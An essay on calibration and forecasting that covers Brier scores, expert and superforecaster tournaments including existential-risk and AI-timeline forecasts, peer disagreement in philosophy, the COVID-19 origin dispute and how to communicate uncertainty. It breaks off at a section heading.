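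Checking calibration requires many predictions at each confidence level. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten predictions at 90% confidence will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance. With 60 predictions, the chance of her getting 70% or fewer right (42 or fewer) is less than 1 in 50,000.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of a set of probability predictions. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

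Suppose someone says she is 90% confident but is right 70% of the time. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 when she is right and 0.81 when she is wrong, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. She could have got the same score without knowing anything by saying 50% every time. If she had said 70%, her expected score would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, so her overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of what she knew.

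In general, if someone states a probability p for events that happen a fraction q of the time,

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Here q(1 − q) is the uncertainty that remains given what she knows, and (p − q)² is the penalty for stating p when she believes q. The penalty is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who wants a good score should say what she really thinks. For this reason, Moore and Healy paid their students by a closely related rule.

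A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. She is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09, because she is better at telling wet days from dry ones.

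### Hard questions, odd questions and noise

In a classic calibration study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. According to Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people were right 53% of the time but were 68% confident on average. When they predicted whether 12 stocks would rise or fall, they were right 47% of the time and 65% confident. The gap narrowed on easier questions, and once people got more than about 80% right, they often became underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect.

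Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues objected in 1991 that researchers tend to pick misleading questions. Someone who knows that capitals are usually large may be right to feel 80% sure that a country's capital has more people than another city there. She will look overconfident if the researcher asks about Canberra and Sydney, then Ottawa and Toronto, because in both pairs the capital is smaller. Overconfidence shrinks when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar category. Moore and Healy reply that random draws include some very easy questions, on which people underestimate themselves, so errors in opposite directions may cancel out. Part of Gigerenzer's objection also applies to Moore and Healy's own experiment, because they deliberately wrote unusually easy or hard quizzes.

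Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu raised another objection, that random noise in stated confidence can look like overconfidence. Suppose a man is right 80% of the time on every question, but his stated confidence varies randomly between 70%, 80% and 90%. He looks overconfident when he says 90% and underconfident when he says 70%, though on average he is neither. Noise can also raise average confidence if the scale has a minimum. When a question has two possible answers, nobody's confidence in the one they choose should be below 50%, so someone who is purely guessing can only overstate their confidence. This may explain some of the 15-point gap in the drawings experiment, though it would take a great deal of noise to explain all of it.

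The objections are good reasons not to quote a single figure for how overconfident people are, but they have not overturned the finding that people are overconfident. Nor does overconfidence seem to be confined to students. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, too readily judging things to be true.

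Physical constants make a fairer test than trivia, because nobody chose them to trick anyone and physicists state the uncertainty of their own measurements. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012, reprinted from 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared past estimates of constants such as the speed of light with later, better values and found that the error ranges had been too narrow. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, which differs from Birge's by four times his stated error.

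Repeating a measurement shows how much the readings scatter, but it cannot reveal a fault in the apparatus that shifts them all in the same direction. Physicists have to use judgement to allow for such faults, and they allowed too little. They may also have looked for faults when a result disagreed with the accepted value and stopped once it agreed, much as Paul searched one report harder than the other. These errors had nothing to do with politics, and the physicists were as skilled with numbers as anyone.

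### Political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. By 2003 he had about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue, were more accurate than the experts. Events the experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen. They were no more accurate in their own specialities than well-informed outsiders.

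How the experts thought mattered more than their politics. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels to distinguish hedgehogs, who explain a great deal with one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many ideas and qualify them. Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs, who did worst on long-range forecasts in their own fields, where one might have expected them to do best.

Tetlock also checked whether experts learned from their mistakes. Before some of the events, he asked them how likely each outcome was if their own view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was. Those two answers give a likelihood ratio, which determines how much the expert should revise their confidence in their own view once the outcome is known. Experts whose forecasts had failed generally revised it less than their answers implied, and hedgehogs revised it least. Many said they had been almost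 right, or right but too early.

Checking experts' stated confidence against outcomes is a more telling test than comparing people with different opinions, because each expert set the standard in advance and can't use a different prior as an excuse for missing it. The test still doesn't prove a motive, since someone may honestly learn from events that the original question left out something important. But it is suspicious if people discover this mainly when they have been wrong.

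### Forecasting tournaments

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves the American intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast elections, conflicts and economic events, mostly less than a year ahead. The team called the top 2% of volunteers superforecasters. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, gives the superforecasters' first-year Brier score as 0.25, compared with 0.37 for everyone else. Scores in the book are double those on the scale above, where these would be about 0.125 and 0.185.

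A group picked for doing well usually includes some people who were lucky, so its results in later years are better evidence of skill. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across the whole tournament, they were more accurate about events 300 days away than other volunteers were about events 100 days away. The project also put superforecasters in teams with one another, and many of them worked very hard, so individual talent doesn't explain all of their success.

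*Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, examines how the volunteers revised their forecasts, using more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. The least accurate tended to repeat their first forecast or to change it rarely and by a lot. Under Bayes' rule, news that arrives in small pieces calls for small revisions. For example, a forecaster who puts an event at 60% might read a report that is 1.2 times as probable if the event is coming as if it is not. She should then move to 64%.

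Frequent revision does not necessarily make people better forecasters. Someone who keeps updating a forecast will score better simply because the answer becomes clearer as the deadline approaches. But this cannot fully explain the better scores, because forecasters who revised in small steps owed their advantage to better first forecasts, which left them less to correct.

### A tournament about human extinction

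Tournaments like this need questions that can be answered quickly and are neither hopeless nor obvious. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist points out that most evidence about forecasting comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to threats to humanity's survival, because it takes so long to find out who was right and good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

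The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to get around this. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mainly on particular risks. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy on short-run questions, for persuading others, and for predicting what others would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type, and finally argued in groups that combined superforecasters with experts. The superforecasters' and experts' medians were still far apart at the end.

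| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people are left) | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they already thought, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

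Some participants offer more ordinary explanations. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one complains of hasty notes, mostly anonymous teammates and feedback that often took more than a week, by which time the details were forgotten. Another missed live conversations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account is quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought that 59 questions had spread the arguments too thinly. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. These problems make it hard to treat the result as a fair test of whether argument works. They explain less well why most of the few forecasters the organisers went back to in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, did not want to change their answers.

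It is also unclear how literally to take very small probabilities. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds (such as 1 in 10,000) gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, but the organisers had not tested that.

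### What the first answers showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%, to what happened in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

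Each of the four results alone favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. The right figure for all four together is probably much nearer to that than to the figure of about 65 to 1 they would give if they were independent and each group were a single person. They are not independent because they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in AI.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters said $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat either a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's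 forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula.

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. The leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd reports underestimating it too.

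The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress does not show that they were also wrong about the danger, because it explains only part of their low estimate of that danger. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AI would match human abilities generally by 2070, their median forecast of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to just 1%. Most of their disagreement with the experts was about what such an AI would do, which the benchmarks do not test.

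### A forecast revised in public

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published its expectations in enough detail for others to follow each change. It began with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, though its median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier and said they felt somewhat more confident.

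Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved their timelines sharply forward. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even the version of their model with the fastest progress had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

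Because the authors published a number, readers can see how badly the METR estimate fitted their model, and the authors ask why the model was wrong. If they had written only that AI might soon speed up its own development, they could have presented the estimate as what they had expected all along. One such surprise does not prove overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster should expect one in 25 of her 4% events to happen. The question is also unresolved, because METR's figure is an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

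Numbers also make it easier to disagree precisely. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are updating too quickly. He objects to a forecast that gives a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028. He argues that the METR report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but not that automated research would quickly produce such an AI.

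### Questions that never resolve

The outcome in 2100 will hardly help settle who was right in 2022 about the risk of human extinction from AI. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives, the evidence will barely separate them. A 3% chance of extinction implies a 97% chance of survival, and a 0.4% chance implies 99.6%, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

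In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risks, so it gave no reason to trust one side over the other about the long run. This may change as more questions resolve in 2030, but a later project by the institute suggests limits to how much such questions can narrow the disagreement. The project brought together people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and people who put it at 0.12%, and had them look for questions resolving by 2030 that would do the most to change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to close the gap by about one percentage point. The two sides' views were closer over longer periods. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the worried group put the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

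In disputes about causes, predicting study results accurately doesn't guarantee being right about the cause. Two economists who disagree about how the minimum wage affects jobs could each predict what the next ten studies will find, then compare Brier scores. This would be worth doing, and might show that one understands the research much better than the other. But if all ten studies rely on a survey that misses small firms, an economist could predict every result correctly and still be wrong about the effect on jobs.

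## How confident to be, and how to say so, when informed people disagree

When a question never gets a definite answer, people cannot check their confidence against the outcome, but they can compare their conclusions with those of others who know the subject. If two equally able colleagues study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, and it could be either. Philosophers disagree about how much this should lower each person's confidence.

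### Disagreement as a sign of error

Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly, with a 20% tip. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. These two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is tired or drunk. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that each should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

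Her friend's answer is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliably she has judged the first-order evidence, which here is the bill. It gives her no new information about the bill, which she can already see. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) gives the example of someone who does a calculation in a sealed chamber and then learns that the air is low in oxygen, which makes people bad at arithmetic while they still feel clear-headed. Feeling sure of his answer doesn't justify dismissing the warning, since he would feel sure even if the low oxygen had impaired him.

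Conciliatory views require people to move substantially towards the opinions of those who seem equally well placed to judge, while steadfast views allow them to stay closer to their own. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen says the two camps differ mainly over whether a person may dismiss a disagreement because of the reasoning behind her original opinion. Conciliationists say she may not. If she and a friend calculate different answers, she can't argue "The answer is $43, so you must be wrong", because that relies on the calculation in doubt. She needs an independent reason, such as knowing that her friend has been drinking.

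Sometimes she can keep her answer, as she could have if her friend had said a share was $450, more than the whole bill. Checking that a share is smaller than the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and her friend evidently wouldn't have done it.

Christensen also considers two weather forecasters with equally good records. Before they look at the data, both would agree that if they end up disagreeing, each is equally likely to be wrong. When they do disagree, each finds her own reasoning convincing. But each knew in advance that she would, so this is no reason to change her estimate of who is wrong.

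Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that favouring one's own opinion over an equal's leads to absurdity. Two friends who think themselves equally good at judging horse races watch a long series of close finishes without learning the official results. If one of them can reasonably be 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree, then after a hundred disagreements she can be almost certain that she has been right more often than he has. She could then conclude that she is the better judge just by comparing his opinions with hers.

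Giving two opinions equal weight does not always mean averaging them. If two economists both start at 50% and each reaches 70% after reading separate, independent studies, their combined evidence supports about 84%, because the likelihood ratios multiply. If they read the same studies, their agreement mainly shows that neither has made a careless mistake.

### What the first-order evidence still counts for

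Kelly (2011) objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence warrants 20% credence in a hypothesis. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while another misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%. Kelly accepts that the first person should perhaps move a little, but finds it implausible that both should move equally far when only one was mistaken.

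People who agree can also share an error. If the evidence warrants 30% and two people misread it as warranting 70% and 90%, they can average their estimates to get 80%. The equal weight view seems to imply that 80% is now the reasonable credence for both, though each has misjudged the evidence badly.

Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which a reasonable credence depends on both the first-order evidence and other people's judgments of it. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues. One by one, they independently examine it and judge it unsound. She should become less confident, even though the proof is correct. Even the first colleague's opinion should have some effect, because otherwise she could ignore each colleague in turn. As more people judge the proof, their combined opinions count for more relative to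 the proof itself.

Both sides therefore agree that disagreement should usually lower confidence. Kelly is right that comparing notes does not turn a shared mistake into a good judgement. But his view is hard to apply, because someone who has misread the evidence usually feels as sure as someone who has read it correctly. If both follow the rule that whoever judged the evidence better should change their view less, neither will change their view. Kelly replies, correctly, that good and bad reasoning can feel the same without being equally justified, but this doesn't help the person who has to decide what to believe. She is better off treating the disagreement as a reason to recheck her work by a different method, such as dividing the bill on paper.

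### Who counts as equally well placed

The equal weight view seems to require people to give up almost every opinion they hold on politics, religion or philosophy. Christensen largely accepts this for subjects in which able people often disagree. In his later paper he cites a 2020 survey in which two randomly chosen philosophers were likely to disagree on about half of 100 questions. A philosopher who is right about most of them must be either very lucky or exceptionally talented, and few have good grounds to think they are either. Research may benefit when people are irrationally confident in competing theories, because they work harder to defend them, but Christensen says this does not make their confidence reasonable.

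Elga tries to avoid the problem by limiting who counts as a peer. A peer is someone who is equally likely to be right if the two disagree. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible, and also about whether humans have souls, what rights people have and how to treat dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she does not expect Beth to be as good a judge of abortion as she is. If Ann set aside her views on all of them, she would have no basis for assessing Beth's moral judgement.

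Elga adds that Ann should still listen to Beth's arguments with an open mind, and that people whose disagreements are less deep should often concede more than they do. Even so, his answer makes it easy for people to trust only those who already agree with them. Beth can reason about Ann in the same way, and at least one of them is wrong. Two economists who disagree about the minimum wage have less excuse for dismissing each other, because they largely share standards for judging a study and can check how well each has done on other questions.

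### Whether the conciliatory view undermines itself

Philosophers who seem to be peers disagree about the conciliatory view, so if peers who disagree should suspend judgement, these philosophers should suspend judgement about it. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, argues that no reply is likely to rescue the view, because other able philosophers will dispute the reply too. He accepts that this does not show the view is false, but he argues that its supporters cannot reasonably believe it and should abandon it.

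One reply is that a rule for forming beliefs may have to exempt itself. *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (Elga 2010) compares such a rule to a consumer magazine that rates toasters rigorously but always ranks itself first among consumer magazines. When a reader complains, the editors answer that they could not consistently recommend a toaster while also saying that a magazine with contrary recommendations was better. Christensen is unconvinced, because people who think about disagreement are as prone to error as people who think about anything else in philosophy.

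In Christensen's example, a student learns that more experienced students reject epistemic modesty in favour of trusting one's own mind. She modestly concludes that they are probably right, but she continues to lower her confidence when others disagree with her. She now believes in a way that she thinks is irrational, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia. Christensen prefers to accept this consequence of modesty, and argues that it can be reasonable. Evidence that people often make mistakes on such questions justified her caution, and she still has that evidence whichever theory of rationality she accepts.

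Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, separates the claims specific to disagreement from the general claim that evidence of one's unreliability should affect one's beliefs. Justin thinks that philosophers have not yet settled the general claim, but that if it is true, the conciliatory view probably follows.

A steadfast view can be held consistently. Kelly, in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, says that the many people who reject his view give him no good reason to doubt it. But consistency is a weak recommendation, since a dogmatist can be consistent too. The consistency objection also matters less in practice than in philosophy, because someone who is only 60% confident that disagreement should lower her confidence still has a reason to lower it somewhat.

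### Putting a number on self-doubt

An economist who advises a trade union judges that some evidence favours a hypothesis, H, by 20 to 1. Her hypothesis is that a higher minimum wage would not reduce employment. A sound judge would reach this verdict with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.04 if it is false, which gives the ratio of 20. But she thinks there is a 30% chance that her sympathies would lead her to the same verdict with probability 0.8 either way. Then

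probability of her verdict if H is true = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.8

probability of her verdict if H is false = 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.268

likelihood ratio = 0.8 / 0.268 ≈ 3

If she was undecided beforehand, she should now be about 75% confident, not 95%. This holds even if she has found no mistake in her reasoning, and there may be none.

Her verdict would be worth only slightly more if the evidence seemed overwhelming. Even if a sound judge would never reach it when H is false, the 30% chance of bias would keep the ratio from rising above 3.3. Reducing that chance would help more. If she could cut it to 5%, perhaps by choosing her method before she saw the results, the ratio for her original verdict would be about 10 to 1.

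A colleague's agreement helps only if he could have gone wrong independently. Suppose he reaches the same verdict and has the same 30% chance of bias. If their biases are unrelated, the two verdicts are worth about 9 to 1. If the same sympathies sway either both of them or neither, the verdicts are worth only 3.3 to 1. A hundred people who agree may therefore be little better evidence than one if they share a motive or learned the subject from the same teacher.

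The 30% is a guess, and introspection is a poor way to make it. She would do better to ask how often people with similar commitments reach the answer they prefer. If she was undecided about H, she should also raise her estimate of bias to about 45% after reaching the verdict she wanted. But she should not use the 45% to discount the same verdict again, because that would repeat the double counting that misled Paul.

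### Deferring to informed opinion

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should usually set aside their own convictions and adopt an idealised consensus of those who know the subject. In one of its examples, an amateur day trader who thinks a share is cheap should ask why professionals with more information have not already bought it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against such modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He thinks experts are hard to beat where someone can profit by correcting their mistakes, as in the stock market, but not everywhere. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought had kept money too tight for years at enormous cost. Its officials would not have got rich by getting the policy right, and nobody else could profit by fixing it. Yudkowsky sided with economists who criticised the bank. When Japan's growth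 improved after the bank loosened its policy, he took this as support for their view.

Someone who always defers to experts discards what she knows that they don't, or that their incentives lead them to ignore. Yudkowsky also warns that people can use demands for modesty to put down anyone who lacks status. People can choose a comparison group to suit the answer they want. For example, a person with a new idea can be grouped with both inventors and cranks, and a critic who mentions only the cranks has not examined the idea.

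Both sides agree that outsiders who reject informed opinion are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but they disagree about how well outsiders can tell when they are right. A few successes don't show that someone is good at this, because he may remember them better than his failures. A more useful record would list every time he backed his own judgement against informed opinion and how confident he was at the time. But someone who defers also has to judge whose opinion is informed, and her own views may influence that choice.

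If everyone defers, people may also mistake one opinion for many. Nine economists who adopt a tenth's conclusion add no evidence for it, but a reader may count ten separate opinions. *In defence of epistemic modesty* therefore distinguishes a person's credence by her own lights from her credence all things considered. She might say that the evidence as she sees it warrants 80%, but that she is 60% confident after allowing for what others think. Lewis suggests that the first number is usually more useful to publish, because others can combine it with their own. Stating both avoids misleading readers who want to know what she actually believes.

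### The origin of COVID-19

People who have studied the origin of COVID-19 disagree about whether the virus reached humans from an animal or through research in Wuhan. Those who favour an animal origin point out that many of the earliest known patients were linked to the Huanan seafood market, and that others lived near it. Traders there sold live mammals that can catch the virus, such as raccoon dogs, and investigators found traces of the virus in the part of the market where many of those animals had been kept. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and doctors may have noticed cases there because they were looking there.

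Those who think a research accident is the more likely origin point out that Wuhan has a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses, while the closest known wild relatives of the virus live more than a thousand kilometres away. The virus also has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human cells and is absent from its close known relatives. In 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology was a partner in an unsuccessful grant proposal that discussed adding such sites to coronaviruses. But similar sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses, and no public evidence shows that the laboratory had this virus, or an ancestor close enough to have given rise to it, before the outbreak.

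Saar Wilf, the founder of Rootclaim, a company that uses Bayes' rule to analyse disputed questions, bet $100,000 that COVID-19 had a research-related origin. Peter Miller took the other side, and they debated over three long sessions in front of two judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician. In early 2024 both judges decided for Miller. Wilf paid but did not change his mind, and said he lost because the judges had mishandled the probabilities.

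The two debaters gave very different weights to the same facts. Miller thought there was only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that an outbreak from a laboratory would first appear at that market. Wilf thought this was much less of a coincidence, because the virus spreads easily in crowded, cold markets and a later outbreak in Beijing was also discovered at one. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the final odds of six people who had worked through the evidence, including himself, the debaters and the judges. The odds spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Without Miller's figure, which Alexander did not think was entirely serious, they still spanned about seven. Without Wilf's as well, they spanned a factor of about 50.

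Multiplying likelihood ratios for facts that are not independent can easily produce extreme odds. An analyst might consider three facts about an outbreak: the first patients worked at the market, other early patients lived nearby, and the nearest hospitals reported cases first. She gives each fact a probability of 0.8 if the outbreak began at the market and 0.04 if it began elsewhere, a ratio of 20. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8,000 to 1.

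Now suppose there is a 10% chance that investigators found this pattern mainly because they searched around the market, and would have been as likely to find it wherever the outbreak began. The three facts together then favor a market origin by only about 10 to 1, because a single mistake could explain all of them. Likewise, the laboratory's location, its research interests and the unusual cleavage site are all much weaker evidence for a laboratory origin if its scientists never worked on a virus like this one.

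American intelligence agencies are also divided. The table combines the government's 2023 account of their positions with the CIA's announcement in January 2025.

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Infected animal | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA | Research-related | Low |
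| One other agency | Undecided | – |

The agencies' confidence levels describe how good their information is, not how probable the conclusion is. Low confidence means the information is scarce, fragmentary or of doubtful reliability. One agency could put the chance of a laboratory origin at 55% and another at 45%, and they would appear on opposite sides of the table although they barely disagreed. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that their country's foreign intelligence service had been more specific in 2020, putting the chance of a laboratory accident at 80–95%.

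Scientists with relevant expertise have instead leaned toward a natural origin. In a survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published in 2024, 168 experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77%, though one in five thought some other origin at least as likely. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied information it had requested. Neither side had produced evidence that settled the question, such as an infected animal from the supply chain or a laboratory record of the virus from before the outbreak.

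Someone who defers to the scientists would reach a different answer from someone who defers to the CIA. The scientists know more about viruses, but some may not want their field to have caused a pandemic. The agencies may have secret information, but outsiders cannot examine it, and political leaders may prefer that the agencies reach a particular conclusion. These are reasons to be less confident about the origin, but they are not evidence for either one.

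### How readers interpret "likely"

In 1951 an American intelligence report described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. An official told him he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds, so Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

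American agencies now attach a range to each term, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". These definitions help only readers who know and use them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel. Readers tended to take the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and they interpreted the same word differently from one another. Their answers came closer to the official meanings when the sentences gave the numerical range next to the word.

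Vague wording also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took hundreds of thousands of forecasts from the tournament that produced the superforecasters and rounded them to a few broad categories like the ones intelligence agencies use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

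A writer who puts the probability of an animal origin at 70%, and adds that a laboratory record of the virus from November 2019 would bring her below 10%, tells readers how confident she is and what would change her mind. Others can then check whether she has updated as promised, or dispute one of her likelihood ratios instead of her character. If she had only called an animal origin "quite possible", she could later claim to have been right whatever investigators found. A number can look more exact than the reasoning behind it, but she can add a range and explain what the number is based on.

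### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes hide uncertainty because they fear that people will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower.

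Participants noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a numerical range or a vague verbal statement. The range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all, while the verbal statement reduced it more. The experiments mostly measured reactions to one short text, so they don't show what happens when people hear about uncertainty repeatedly or when a powerful opponent exploits it.

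Confident claims can also reduce trust later if they turn out to be wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Eleonore Batteux and colleagues gave 328 people in the UK either a certain or an openly uncertain announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, followed by information that contradicted it. People who had read the certain announcement lost more faith in the vaccine. This is a good reason to say from the start that a conclusion may change, rather than present a later revision as unforeseeable.

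Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) reached a similarly encouraging result in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. They compared persuasive messages about nuclear power and COVID-19 vaccines with balanced ones that also gave the drawbacks. People who were neutral or sceptical about the subject, who are often the people it is most important for a persuasive message to reach, found the balanced messages more trustworthy.

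*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that stating a margin of error usually did no harm and sometimes helped, but telling people that experts disagreed tended to have negative effects. Disagreement among experts is harder to describe than a range because readers also need to know how many hold each view and why.

### False balance and evasive humility

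A journalist who quotes one expert on each side may lead readers to think that experts are evenly split. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined a sample of articles on global warming published in leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was natural, although scientists were much less divided.

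Quoting both sides can make experts seem more divided, even to readers who have the numbers. In an experiment by Derek Koehler (2016), participants saw how many members of an expert panel held each opinion. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, although they had seen the same counts. A writer can give both arguments and still say that one has much more support, but two quotations of equal length will probably make some readers forget the difference.

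The opposite error is to present a majority as though it were unanimous. In the survey about COVID-19, the average of 77% gives readers more information than either "experts think the virus came from an animal," which leaves out a substantial minority, or "experts are divided," which hides which way most of them lean.

Sounding humble can also be a way to avoid saying anything that might prove wrong. An economist who tells a minister that the evidence on minimum wages is mixed may be protecting her reputation, especially if she privately thinks that large job losses are unlikely. The minister still has to set a wage and must guess what the economist meant. Worse, people who benefit from inaction can demand certainty that no study could provide. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

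When people say they are uncertain, it helps to ask them for a rough probability and an example of evidence that would change it. A careful person may answer between 40% and 60% and explain which missing study would narrow the range. Someone who cannot name any such evidence is no readier to revise his opinion than a dogmatist, even though he has not committed to a view.

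## Tests of safeguards against bias and overconfidence

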